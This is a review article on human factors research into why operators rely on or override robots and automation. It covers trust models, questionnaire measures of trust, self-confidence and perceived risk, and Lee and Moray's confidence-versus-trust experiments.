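# Self-confidence and perceived risk in people's decisions to rely on or override a robot teammate

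## What decides whether a person relies on a robot or overrides it?

A person who works with a partly autonomous robot can usually take over from it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long asked why people do or don't take over. Much of their work concerns trust in the machine. How well people think they would do the job themselves and how much harm they expect if something goes wrong also affect the choice.

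An operator might, for example, supervise a search robot from outside a building damaged by an earthquake. The robot steers itself from room to room while she watches through its camera, and she can take over with a joystick or press a stop button at any moment. If it turns towards a stairwell full of rubble, she can let it continue, stop it, or drive it herself. Robots already do the physical part of such work. People's Daily Online's *Robotics competition drives emergency response innovation in S China's Guangzhou* (2026) describes robotic dogs locating trapped people through thick smoke, and *Firefighting Robots* (Baker, 2026) lists clearing debris and entering hazardous places among fire services' uses for robots.

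### What the operator thinks and what she does

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The operator trusts the robot to the extent that she expects it to find survivors without getting stuck or bringing down a wall.

Self-confidence is an operator's belief that she can do the task without the robot's help. Here the task is driving the robot by joystick through a camera, which is hard. Sheridan points out in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a chapter on space robots, that operators easily lose track of where a remote arm is and how fast it is moving, because video gives them no peripheral vision and a poor sense of depth. A firefighter who would readily climb a flight of stairs herself may have good reason to doubt that she can steer a robot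 up it.

Decision confidence is narrower. It is how sure a person is that one of her answers or choices is right. An operator who is very confident in her driving may still be unsure whether a grey shape on the thermal image is a person or a radiator.

Perceived risk is a person's estimate of how likely a harmful outcome is and how bad it would be. The actual risk may be quite different. If she has heard that a staircase is cracked, her perceived risk goes up, whether or not the report is true.

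People rely on a robot when they let it act or when they follow its advice, and override it when they take control, stop it, or decide against its advice. An observer can log both behaviours, but trust, self-confidence, decision confidence and perceived risk are states of mind that researchers must ask about or infer. Any of these can change while the others stay the same, so someone who sees only the joystick log can misjudge the operator's trust. She may trust the robot as much as ever but take the joystick when she hears a voice under the rubble, because a mistake would now do far more harm. Or she may lose trust in the robot after it hits a door frame but leave it in charge because the radio link has become so slow that she expects to do worse herself.

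### Supervisory control and the forms an override takes

The operator manages machines that do the work, a job engineers call supervisory control. Sheridan explains the term by comparing the operator to a supervisor who directs and monitors a subordinate. The operator gives a computer goals, constraints, plans and orders, and receives reports of progress and difficulties, along with raw sensor data on request. The robot carries out the task with its own sensing and computation. One person can supervise many robots this way.

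Supervisory control began as a way to deal with long signal delays, which make it hard to steer a distant machine continuously. Sheridan adds that it helps even without a delay, because avoiding a collision or keeping hold of an object sometimes requires a faster reaction than a distant operator can manage. So being able to override a robot does not guarantee that a person can do better than the robot.

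The most complete override is to take manual control. The person and the computer can share control, each handling part of the same movement, or trade it, so that one of them has the whole task at a time. Trading adds work at each switch. With a remote arm, for instance, the operator's hand controller and the arm may be in different positions, and she has to resolve the mismatch before she can do anything useful. A veto is simpler, because she just presses stop and the robot stays where it is. She can also override the robot without touching the controls by rejecting its advice, as when its software marks a room as empty and she sends a rescue team in anyway.

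Taking manual control, vetoing an action and rejecting advice draw on different beliefs about oneself. Manual control requires driving skill, whereas a veto requires only the judgement that the robot's next action is a bad one. An operator who could never drive the robot on stairs may still see that it should keep off them. Rejecting advice depends mostly on decision confidence. A single question about "confidence" will therefore miss some of the beliefs behind an override.

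Outside the laboratory, overrides are often partial. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) describes Automated Route Setting, which sets routes for trains on parts of the British railway. It works from the timetable and decides which trains get priority when some are late. Signallers can switch it off, but they rarely do so except in extreme disruption. More often they disable it over one stretch of track, or set a route themselves before the system gets to it. The system doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to judge from experience when to step in. The search robot's operator could similarly let it roam the corridors but forbid the stairs, or leave it in charge with her thumb on the stop button. Lee and See discuss reliance as engaging or disengaging automation, but they concede that this simplifies something more graded.

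### Misuse, disuse and calibration

Whether an override is wise depends on how the robot would have done compared with the person. Parasuraman and Riley, writing in 1997, gave the field its names for the two ways of getting this wrong. Misuse is overreliance on automation. Disuse is its neglect or underuse, for which they name false alarms as a common cause. Applied to the operator's choice, the terms fall out like this:

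| | Person relies | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot would do better than the person** | Appropriate reliance | Disuse |
| **Robot would do worse than the person** | Misuse | Appropriate override |

Lee and See describe cases of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit.

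The table sorts choices by the odds at the time. The outcome can be misleading, since the robot may still fall down the stairs after a sound decision to take over. Disuse is harder to spot than misuse because a robot's failure is visible when the operator relies on it, but nobody finds out what it would have done when she overrides it. Balfe and colleagues class the signallers' interventions as disuse of the automation. By the table's standard, that label fits only where the system would have set the route at least as well as the signaller did.

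To land in the right cells, people need calibration, the match between a belief and the actual performance it is about. Lee and See apply the word to trust. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and it may lead to misuse. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's capabilities, and it may lead to disuse. They also describe two other aspects of how well trust fits a machine. *Resolution* is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large improvement in the robot barely changes the operator's trust. *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An operator with high specificity trusts the robot on flat floors but doubts it on stairs, and she revises her view when dust covers the camera. An operator with low specificity has a single opinion of the whole machine, which may be right on average but wrong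 for stairs.

A person whose trust in a robot is well calibrated can still choose badly. In a hypothetical example, a robot gets through 80 of every 100 stairwells, and its operator would get through 90 using the joystick. She knows the robot's record exactly, so her trust is perfectly calibrated, but she believes she would get through only 70. She therefore leaves the robot in charge. If all failures are equally bad, this is misuse, and it happens because she underestimates her own ability.

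Suppose the robot's 20 failures leave it wedged on a step, while half of the operator's 10 drop masonry onto someone below. Most people would then call the robot the better choice despite its lower success rate. "Better" in the table must therefore include how bad the failures are as well as how often they happen. An operator who misjudges the harm can choose wrongly even with an accurate view of both success rates.

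### How trust guides reliance without fixing it

Lee and See wrote their review partly because research on trust and reliance had produced findings that seemed to conflict. To address this, they separated concepts that earlier definitions had combined. Some authors had defined trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to act or as the state of being exposed to risk. Lee and See adopted a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs form the basis of attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour.

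For the search robot, the sequence starts with what the operator believes about the machine. Lee and See sort these beliefs into three kinds. Performance is what the robot does, including its record so far, such as clearing the ground floor without trouble. Process is how it works, for instance that it plans its path from a laser scan and copes badly with glass. Purpose is what its designers built it for, which may have been searching intact warehouses rather than ruins. These beliefs, along with a good deal of feeling, produce some level of trust.

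In Lee and See's model, trust combines with workload, the effort of engaging the automation, perceived risk and self-confidence to form a person's intention to rely on the automation or not. An operator monitoring three robots may leave one alone simply because she is busy. Another may let a robot she doubts try an easy staircase to learn how it behaves, which Lee and See call exploratory behaviour. Even after deciding to hand control back to the robot, an operator may not have time to do it or may select the wrong mode.

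They therefore conclude that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Parasuraman and Riley had earlier also listed trust, mental workload and risk among the influences on the use of automation, but they thought use was difficult to predict because these factors interact and individuals differ greatly.

Relying on a robot also affects later trust in it. When a machine carries out actions rather than only displaying information, people learn how well it works mainly by letting it work. An operator who is slightly doubtful at first and drives by hand gets little evidence that could change her mind, while a slightly more trusting colleague lets the robot run, sees it succeed and trusts it more. Lee and See argue that small initial differences in trust can therefore push people towards fully manual or fully automatic control. Self-confidence presumably has a similar feedback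 loop, since the operator who always drives gets practice that her colleague doesn't.

### Why something must be at stake

The idea of vulnerability in Lee and See's definition comes from older research on organisations. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. They wrote that "the need for trust only arises in a risky situation." The operator could let the search robot cross an empty car park on a training day without trusting it, because she would have nothing to lose.

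Mayer and colleagues distinguish being willing to take a risk from taking it. A supervisor may be willing to trust an employee with an important account, but she is exposed to risk only when she hands it over. They also distinguish perceived risk from trust. They define perceived risk as beliefs about likely gains and losses, apart from considerations about the particular party being trusted. In their example, a farmer who plants crops and hopes for rain takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Likewise, the operator takes a risk on the cracked staircase and trusts or distrusts the robot. In practice, perceived risk and trust are hard to separate, because "the robot might fall" is a thought about both the stairs and the robot.

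Mayer and colleagues then propose that a person compares trust with perceived risk and takes the risk if trust is greater. This rule makes stakes part of the decision, and it explains how someone whose trust in a partner hasn't changed can rely on that partner one day and refuse the next. Applying the rule to robots takes some care, because Mayer and colleagues had in mind relationships between people, in which one sees the partner as acting of their own will. They also gave no common scale for comparing trust with risk.

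The operator often can't avoid the risk by declining to trust the robot, although the rule treats that as the way to do so. If she takes the joystick, the staircase is still cracked, the person is still under the rubble, and she might make mistakes of her own. Mayer and colleagues mention a person's alternatives as part of the context, but their comparison leaves out how good she thinks she would be at the job.

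The simplest proposal, the confidence-versus-trust hypothesis, is that people use the machine when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence and otherwise do the task themselves. The effect of perceived risk is harder to predict. A frightening staircase gives an operator a reason to take over if she thinks she is the safer driver, but a reason to leave the robot in control if she thinks it is. Lee and See's model can include both self-confidence and perceived risk, but it is a diagram of influences and assigns them no weights.

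## How are self-confidence and perceived risk measured alongside trust?

Researchers need to measure each influence in Lee and See's diagram before they can weight it. They mostly do this by asking people, and they have asked about trust far more than about self-confidence or perceived risk. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found about thirty kinds of trust measure in research on automation. The most common was a scale that researchers had written for their own experiment, often with a single question. Razin (2023), in a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, also describes a field with too many constructs and very uneven validation. Two experiments that both report a "trust score" may therefore have measured different things.

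### Trust questionnaires

Researchers on robots and automation keep returning to a few ways of asking about trust.

| Measure | Items | Example | Response scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muir's items | 5 in a recent version for robots | "Overall, how much do you trust the robot teammate?" | 1 to 7 |
| Checklist by Jian, Bisantz and Drury | 12 | "I am wary of the system" | 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely) |
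| Trust Perception Scale-HRI | 40, or 14 in a shorter form | "What percent of the time was the robot reliable" | 0 to 100% |
| Rating repeated during the task | 1 | Trust in a threat detector, after every trial | A line from no trust at all to absolute trust |

Muir's items come from research on automated factory plant. In 1996 Muir and Moray had operators rate their trust on a 100-point scale and then say how confident they were in that rating. Many later researchers dropped the confidence question. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) used the five-item version in the table with 54 people who stacked blocks with a robot arm. Four of the items concern what Lee and See call performance (whether the robot does its job properly, behaves predictably, can be counted on, and acts consistently in similar circumstances),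 and the fifth is directly about trust.

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published their checklist in 2000, and Kohn and colleagues found it to be the most used of the questionnaires with a published source. Some of its statements express trust, such as that the system is reliable, and others express distrust, such as that it is deceptive. Researchers can reverse the distrust answers and combine everything into one score, or report trust and distrust separately. The choice matters if distrust is more than a lack of trust, as some factor analyses suggest. A combined score can be the same for an operator who has just unpacked the search robot, and may have no reason to trust or suspect it, as for a colleague who has seen it find a survivor and also crush a door, and may feel strongly both ways.

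On the Trust Perception Scale-HRI (for human-robot interaction), people instead estimate what percentage of the time a robot does something or has some quality. Researchers can compare at least some of these percentages with the robot's actual record, which they can't do with a rating of 5 out of 7. The full scale is long, so it suits the beginning and end of a session better than the middle.

Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, used twelve of its items after people had solved puzzles with a small talking robot. They added nine items from a questionnaire for industrial robots, including "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy". Ten people in the control group had a conversation with the robot that worked well enough to analyse. Their average trust was 59 out of 100 on the first scale and 39 on the second, for the same robot and the same sessions.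 A trust score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scale produced it. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Confirmatory Factor Analysis Reveals Two Distinct Human–Automation Trust Constructs*, examined which answers vary together and similarly found that the two trust scales they compared measure distinct things.

Researchers track trust during a task by repeating a single rating. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) had 130 people complete 100 ten-second trials with an automated detector that looked for human figures in drone photographs. After each trial, participants marked their trust on a line, which the researchers converted to a number from 0 to 1. Some people adjusted their trust much as the evidence warranted, some hardly trusted the detector at all, and others had trust that rose and fell sharply.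 A questionnaire given only at the end could give someone in the last group the same score as someone whose trust had barely changed.

Even 100 ratings can be too coarse if each covers too much. The least reliable version of that detector was correct in 62% of its judgements: 8 of its 44 alarms were right, compared with 54 of its 56 all-clears. A participant who believed every all-clear and doubted every alarm would have had excellent specificity in Lee and See's sense, but could not have shown this with the single mark allowed on the line.

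### Self-confidence, self-efficacy and confidence in a decision

The best-known question about self-confidence is paired with a question about trust. In 1994 Lee and Moray asked the operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant, "How much did you trust the automatic controller of the steam pump?" and also how much self-confidence they had in controlling the pump themselves. Both answers concern the same job at the same time, so it makes sense to subtract one from the other. Other researchers, including some who study robot teleoperation, have people rate their ability at a task from 0 to 100.

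A self-efficacy scale is much broader. It measures a person's belief that they can cope with a certain kind of challenge, which in this field is usually robots or technology in general. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) used four statements such as "I can solve many of the technical problems I encounter on my own", which people rated on six levels from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

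Decision confidence has to be measured separately for each decision. For example, an operator might rate from 0 to 100 how sure she is that the grey shape in an image is a person. If the robot also gives advice, researchers who want her own confidence have to ask for the rating before they show her that advice. Once she has read that the robot also classified the shape as a person, she will probably feel surer, and her rating will partly reflect what she thinks of the robot.

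These questions are not interchangeable, and even the direction of their correlation with trust can differ. Brauner and colleagues found that people with higher technological self-efficacy trusted robots more (a correlation of 0.49). Chung and Yang, summarizing earlier experiments, report that people with more self-confidence tended to trust automation less and preferred to keep control. The two findings are compatible, since people who are at ease with technology may like robots in general, while people who are good at a particular job may see less reason to hand it over. But a self-efficacy score is the wrong measure for testing the confidence-versus-trust hypothesis, and it might even rise when confidence in doing the job falls.

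The question that Muir and Moray's successors dropped, about how confident people were in their trust ratings, is also easy to confuse with one about self-confidence. An operator can be certain that she doesn't trust the robot and still have no confidence in her own driving.

### Perceived risk

He, Stapel and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*, studied how people judged an automated car on a motorway as it reacted to vehicles that merged or braked nearby. Participants rated their perceived risk and trust aloud after each event. They also rated perceived risk continuously, and He and colleagues found that these ratings matched the spoken ratings well.

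In some other driving experiments, participants periodically estimate the chance of an accident and rate their trust and workload. Their estimates depend on what they count as an accident, which for the search robot could be anything from getting stuck to injuring someone. It would be safer for the researcher to name an outcome and ask separately how likely and how harmful it is.

Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker distinguish perceived situational risk, the danger a person sees in the situation itself, from perceived relational risk, the danger they see in depending on a particular partner. An operator who can send either of two robots up a cracked staircase faces the same situational risk with both, but a higher relational risk with the robot that has fallen before.

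Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker conclude from limited research that perceived situational risk affects whether people rely on automation, and that perceived relational risk has a strong negative relationship with trust. The second conclusion is less informative than it looks, because expecting a partner to let you down is close to what distrust means. *No Risk No Trust* (2019) investigates what drives ratings of both kinds of risk, using nine scenarios with highly automated cars. Participants distinguished levels of risk by the type of traffic and whether vehicles behaved abnormally.

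Neither kind of rating covers the harm the operator herself might cause at the joystick. A researcher who wants to predict an override would do better to ask her what harm she expects if the robot carries on and what harm if she takes over.

Common questionnaires for robots also cover danger, mostly through how safe or uneasy people feel around the machine. That makes sense in a factory, where a person stands next to a robot arm, but the search robot's operator is outside the building and worries about harm to somebody else.

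Risk propensity is a separate measure of a person's general tendency to take risks. Chung and Yang class it with traits such as personality, and researchers can measure it once, before anyone has met the robot. If two operators agree that the robot has a one-in-ten chance of falling, risk propensity might explain why one lets it climb and the other stops it, but not why the same operator would let it climb one day and stop it the next.

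Kohn and colleagues left measures of perceived risk out of their review because they considered risk a property of the situation, unchanged by feedback or a partner's apparent trustworthiness. That may be true of situational risk, but relational risk should rise when a robot falls. Their reasoning also fits poorly with the motorway study, in which He and colleagues found that perceived risk and trust were highly correlated, and that both depended mostly on how nearby vehicles moved relative to the car.

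### A survey that measured all three

Brauner and colleagues published a survey in February 2026 that measured trust, self-efficacy and perceived risk in the same people. The sample of 1,151 people (1,150 according to the abstract) represented the German working population by age and gender. Participants first answered the questions on trust and self-efficacy. Each then read one of six mock newspaper articles, favourable or unfavourable, about industrial robots that work alongside people, and rated the robots' risks and benefits.

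For each scale, the researchers report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer items meant to capture the same thing. It normally ranges from 0 to 1, and researchers commonly accept values above 0.7. Alpha was 0.82 for five trust items adapted from the Jian checklist, 0.83 for the four self-efficacy items, and 0.72 for three perceived-risk items.

These figures are respectable for such short scales, but alpha doesn't show whether a scale measures what it is meant to measure. One of the three risk items reads "I have confidence that collaborative robots are safe", and researchers reverse the answers to get a risk score. This item would fit equally well in a trust questionnaire. When Brauner and colleagues used age, gender, self-efficacy and trust to predict perceived risk, only trust had a significant effect, whichever kind of article people had read. Some of that effect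 may come from the similar wording of the trust and risk items.

Reversed items can also lead to mistakes. According to the paper, people perceived more risk after the unfavourable articles, but its average "perceived risks" are 55.8% after those articles and 61.4% after the favourable ones. The averages of the individual items match these figures only if a high score means that people thought the robots were safe. Reversing the scores gives a perceived risk of about 44% after the unfavourable articles and 39% after the favourable ones, which agrees with the paper's text.

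The survey questions were about collaborative robots in general, and respondents never had to choose between relying on a robot and overriding it. The survey is therefore good evidence that researchers can measure the three attitudes briefly in a large sample, but experiments are needed to test whether people's scores predict when they will override a robot.

### Scoring confidence against performance

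Asking people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 lets researchers check the ratings. For example, the operator might listen to five recordings from a building, say which of several rooms each voice is in, and rate how sure she is after each answer.

| | Recording 1 | Recording 2 | Recording 3 | Recording 4 | Recording 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer** | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
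| **Confidence** | 80 | 70 | 60 | 65 | 40 |

Her mean confidence is (80 + 70 + 60 + 65 + 40) / 5 = 63. Three of her five answers are right, so her accuracy is 60%. Her over- or underconfidence score is her mean confidence minus her accuracy, or +3 points, which means she is very slightly overconfident.

That score doesn't show whether she can tell her good answers from her bad ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC2, the area under the type 2 receiver operating characteristic curve. A type 2 judgement is about her own answers, whereas a type 1 judgement would be about the voice. Researchers can calculate AUROC2 without drawing the curve by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and finding the share of pairs in which she was more confident in the right one, counting a tie as half. Her three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs. She was more confident in the right answer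 in all but one pair, where her confidence was 60 for the right answer and 65 for the wrong one, so her AUROC2 is 5/6, or 0.83. She would score 1 if she were always more confident when she was right, and 0.5 if her confidence were unrelated to whether she was right.

A person can do well on one score and badly on the other. If she added 20 points to every rating, her mean confidence would be 83 and she would be overconfident by 23 points, but her AUROC2 would still be 0.83. If she rated every answer at 60, she would be neither over- nor underconfident, but her AUROC2 would drop to 0.5. She would then know how good she was overall, which helps in deciding who should do the whole job, but she would not know which of her answers to check against the robot's.

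Five answers are far too few for a real study, because changing one rating can change the score. If she had given the fourth recording 55 instead of 65, her AUROC2 would have been a perfect 1. The confidence scale should also depend on the number of possible answers. With only two rooms to choose from, guessing is right 50% of the time, and a confidence of 40 would mean that she thought the other room more likely, so the scale should start at 50.

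Researchers can score a belief about one's ability in the same way if they know how well the person performs. The operator who expected to get through 70 of every 100 stairwells but would get through 90 is underconfident by 20 points. But researchers have to make her drive to find that out, because an operator who always leaves the stairs to the robot produces no record of her own. Self-efficacy scales don't allow this check, since no success rate corresponds to "strongly agree", and neither do most trust questionnaires. A trust rating of 0.66 on the line that Chung and Yang used doesn't mean that the person expects the detector to be right 66% of the time.

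### Behaviour alongside the answers

Most of these experiments also log what people do. Kohn and colleagues count this behaviour as taking a risk with the machine rather than as a direct measure of trust. Mayer and colleagues placed risk-taking after trust.

The simplest records of reliance are the number of takeovers and the share of time the robot spends in automatic mode, and they can give different impressions. During a one-hour search, one operator might take the joystick once for ten minutes, while another takes it ten times for a minute each. The robot is in automatic mode for 83% of the hour in both cases, but the second operator seems much less sure about relying on it.

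The rules of an experiment can also encourage people to rely on the robot. In the block-stacking study by Guo and colleagues, participants could let the robot go ahead with each step or take control themselves. They gave up the reward for a step if they took control, and lost everything they had earned in the task if the pyramid collapsed. Participants who left the robot alone may therefore have trusted it, or may have wanted the money. Guo and colleagues also measured trust through a dictator game, which economists ordinarily use to study generosity. In that game, one player decides how to divide something and the other has no say. The trust game that Kohn and colleagues describe is closer to the definition of trust, because the money a player sends may triple in value and the player depends on the partner to send some back.

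When a robot only gives advice, researchers measure reliance by how often people change their answers to match it. Imagine that the operator judges 20 images alone and then sees the robot's verdicts. Her answers already match the robot's on 14 images, and she changes four of the other six to match. Her final agreement with the robot is 18 out of 20, or 90%, but this overstates her reliance because she followed its advice in only four of the six cases where they had disagreed, or 67%.

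Neither figure shows whether the operator was right to switch. If the robot was wrong about three of the four images on which she switched to its answer, she was too ready to follow it. For this reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of research on AI advice, left out studies that counted only agreement or switching. It found 22 studies that also took account of whether the advice was correct, and 20 of these had people decide in steps, such as before and after the advice.

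Chung and Yang recorded whether participants followed the detector blindly or switched screens to look at the photographs first. Checking is distinct from agreement, since participants who checked and those who didn't might both agree with the detector every time.

Speed is the hardest behaviour to interpret. Researchers have taken a slow decision about a machine's advice as a sign of doubt, but a slow response to an alarm as a sign of too much trust, because it suggests the person wasn't watching. Kohn and colleagues describe the evidence on slow responses to alarms as mixed.

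### When and how to ask

A rating taken at the end of a session depends on memory, and people may have adjusted their opinion to fit what they did. An operator who stopped the robot has a motive to say she never trusted it. Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams*, add that people may give answers they think will make a good impression. Heron and Lau warn that their post-task questionnaires could miss moment-to-moment changes, and they read the scores alongside conversation logs. The last rating before a takeover is the useful one for predicting it.

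Asking more often solves that problem, but each question interrupts the task, and Kohn and colleagues note that interruptions can change the task and make people do it worse. The questions may also affect what people think about. An operator who has to estimate the chance of an accident every minute will presumably think about accidents more than she otherwise would. Shorter questions help a little. In one method, people report only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same, and there is now a three-item version of the Jian checklist.

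Trust ratings also depend on what people know when they answer. Before each rating, Chung and Yang told participants whether the detector had been right, a report the search robot's operator does not get. This feedback makes the ratings easier to interpret, but it ties them closely to the latest result.

Wording is harder to fix because the ideas themselves overlap. The Jian checklist includes a statement about whether the system's actions will have a harmful outcome, so a correlation between the checklist and a risk scale partly reflects risk being measured twice. Holding perceived risk constant in an analysis also removes part of what the checklist measures as trust, which makes trust seem to matter less than it does.

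Self-confidence can affect answers to a trust question in the same way. Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022), in *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, had 30 people drive a Toyota Corolla with driving support on real roads. The drivers rated their trust in the situation 8.2% higher than their trust in the automation, and the researchers presume that the drivers' confidence in their own driving accounted for the difference. Answers to a vague question such as "How much do you trust what is happening?" would have combined trust in the automation with self-confidence.

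Physical signals and behaviour have the same problem. The studies that Kohn et al. reviewed used heart rate and the skin's electrical activity as signs of trust, but these signals also reflect perceived risk. He et al. found that pressing the brake was a good indicator of both high perceived risk and low trust, so researchers can't tell from braking alone whether a driver fears the traffic or doubts the car.

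Finally, a scale may miss a real change in trust. Kohn and colleagues cite evidence that the Jian checklist is less sensitive than some other measures and tends to produce positive answers. Adding items doesn't necessarily help. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared two validated questionnaires with a single question in a COVID-19 triage scenario and found all three equally sensitive to changes in trust. This supports using a single question when time is short, although all three could be equally poor at detecting changes. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) examines the problem for teams of people and autonomous machines, out of concern that questionnaires written for human colleagues or ordinary automation may miss what is particular to such teams. If scores barely change when a robot starts to fail, a researcher may wrongly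 conclude that people took over for reasons other than trust.

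## Do people take over when they trust themselves more than the machine?

In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray ran the best-known test of the confidence-versus-trust hypothesis, with people operating a simulated pasteurisation plant. The strict version of the hypothesis is that people switch to the machine at the point where their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. The loose version is only that people become more likely to use the machine as their trust in it rises relative to their self-confidence. The loose version has held up fairly well in experiments where people choose whether to do a job themselves or leave it to the machine, but the strict version has little support. Both fit the evidence less well when the machine only gives advice. None of these experiments used a robot.

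### Running the plant

The plant had two pumps and a heater, and operators could run each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes a later version in which operators pasteurised orange juice, trying to produce as much as possible without burning it or having to recirculate it. The simulation copied the time lags of a real plant, so operators who changed a setting by hand had to wait to see whether the change was right.

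*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the procedure of Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment. Operators completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days. On trials 26 and 40, a fault kept a pump from responding accurately. Operators rated the plant on a ten-point scale after every trial. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) quotes the instructions, which told operators to "assess the plant's performance" by its predictability, its dependability, their faith in it and their trust in it. The 2024 paper notes that this wording may have led people to base their trust ratings on how well the plant was running.

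Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation covering four experiments on the plant, reports that a fault affected trust over several trials. Lee and Moray could therefore model trust on one trial from trust on the previous trial, the plant's output, and whether a pump had failed.

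Trust alone doesn't explain who takes over. Two operators may lose the same amount of trust in the steam pump after a fault, but if only one of them thinks she can run it by hand, the hypothesis predicts that only she will. In the second experiment, Lee therefore compared operators' use of the controllers with their ratings of trust and self-confidence. Together with individual biases, the ratings explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in use. A third experiment produced the same pattern with different faults.

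In the fourth experiment, Lee looked at what information operators used and found that they monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. Closer monitoring is a third option between leaving the machine alone and taking over, but a record of which mode was on would not show it.

### The equation

Lee and Moray's model predicts how much of a trial an operator will spend in automatic control. Gao and Lee list its ingredients as previous use, the difference between trust and self-confidence, and the operator's own bias:

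*share of automatic control now = φ × share before + A1 × (trust − self-confidence) + A2 × individual bias + noise*

The coefficient φ sets how strongly people stick with what they were doing. A1 sets how much the gap between trust and self-confidence affects their choice between automatic and manual control. The bias term covers a person's lasting preference for one or the other, and the noise term covers variation the other terms don't account for.

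Some invented numbers show how it works. Let φ be 0.8 and A1 be 0.5, and suppose the operator has no bias. She spent 60% of the last trial in automatic control and rates her trust at 70 out of 100. If her self-confidence is 50, the equation gives 0.8 × 60 + 0.5 × (70 − 50) = 58%. If her self-confidence is 80, it gives 0.8 × 60 + 0.5 × (70 − 80) = 43%. If her ratings then stay the same, her predicted share of automatic control goes on changing:

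| Self-confidence | Next trial | Second trial | Third trial | Fourth trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50** | 58% | 56% | 55% | 54% |
| **80** | 43% | 29% | 19% | 10% |

The more self-confident operator ends up doing nearly everything by hand, but takes several trials to get there. Because of this inertia, a single takeover, or the lack of one, is weak evidence of what a person thinks of the machine at that moment.

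In the other row, the operator trusts the machine more than herself, yet her use of it still drifts down towards 50%. With φ at 0.8, each trial keeps only four-fifths of the previous share, and the other terms have to make up the rest. An operator who rated the machine and herself equally would drift towards zero unless she had a bias in favour of automation. A bias term worth 10 points would hold her at 50%. So the equation expresses the loose reading of the hypothesis. More trust relative to self-confidence always raises the predicted share, but there is no threshold where the two are equal.

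Lee found in the third experiment that operators' biases corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation. This suggests that the bias term doesn't just account for whatever the ratings fail to explain.

Shares such as 58% and 43% would be unusual in an actual trial. Gao and Lee analysed data from 24 people who ran the orange-juice version in four-minute trials, and found that most spent either all of a trial in automatic control or none of it. An S-shaped curve fits this better than a straight line. In Gao and Lee's simulation, the curve gives a 61% chance of automatic control when trust and self-confidence are equal. The chance rises to 95% when trust is half a unit higher on the simulation's scale, and falls to 11% when it is half a unit lower. Because the curve is steep around the middle, it comes closer to the strict reading than Lee and Moray's equation does. But it isn't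 quite centred on the point where trust and self-confidence are equal, because Gao and Lee built in a preference for automation to match what operators did.

Operators in their simulation also switch only when the difference between trust and self-confidence passes a threshold. An operator using the machine takes over once her self-confidence exceeds her trust by a certain amount, and an operator in manual control switches to the machine once her trust exceeds her self-confidence by some margin. Two people with identical trust and self-confidence ratings could therefore differ in whether they use the machine, depending on how they started. Without the threshold, the simulated operators switched back and forth far more than the real ones.

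The high share of explained variance, 60.9% to 86.5%, doesn't tell us how well trust and self-confidence predict the moment of an override. Previous use is also one of the predictors, and people who rarely change mode are easy to predict from what they did last. If an operator spends 25 trials in automatic control and then 25 in manual, predicting that she will repeat her last choice is right for 48 of the 49 trials after the first and wrong only on the trial where she takes over.

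### Choosing who does the job

A few later researchers also let people turn a machine on or off, and their results mostly agree with Lee and Moray's. Patton's 2023 dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviews this work and adds three experiments. It cites Riley (1995) as finding the same relationship between trust, self-confidence and use.

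De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis tested this in 2003 with a task in which people could plan a route themselves or leave it to an automatic planner. According to Patton, they also found that people who had more confidence in themselves than trust in the system were less likely to use it. People chose the planner more often when it was more reliable, as one would expect if its mistakes reduced people's trust in it. But people who planned badly by hand were no more likely to hand the job over than people who planned well. Poor performers may therefore not step aside. This doesn't contradict the hypothesis, which is about self-confidence rather than skill, because the bad planners may not have known they were bad.

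People who used the planner before trying the job by hand trusted it less, relative to their self-confidence, than people who planned by hand first. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh reported in 2000 that people felt more self-confident if they did a task manually first. They also found that a machine's reliability changed people's trust in it but not their self-confidence, so the two ratings measure different things.

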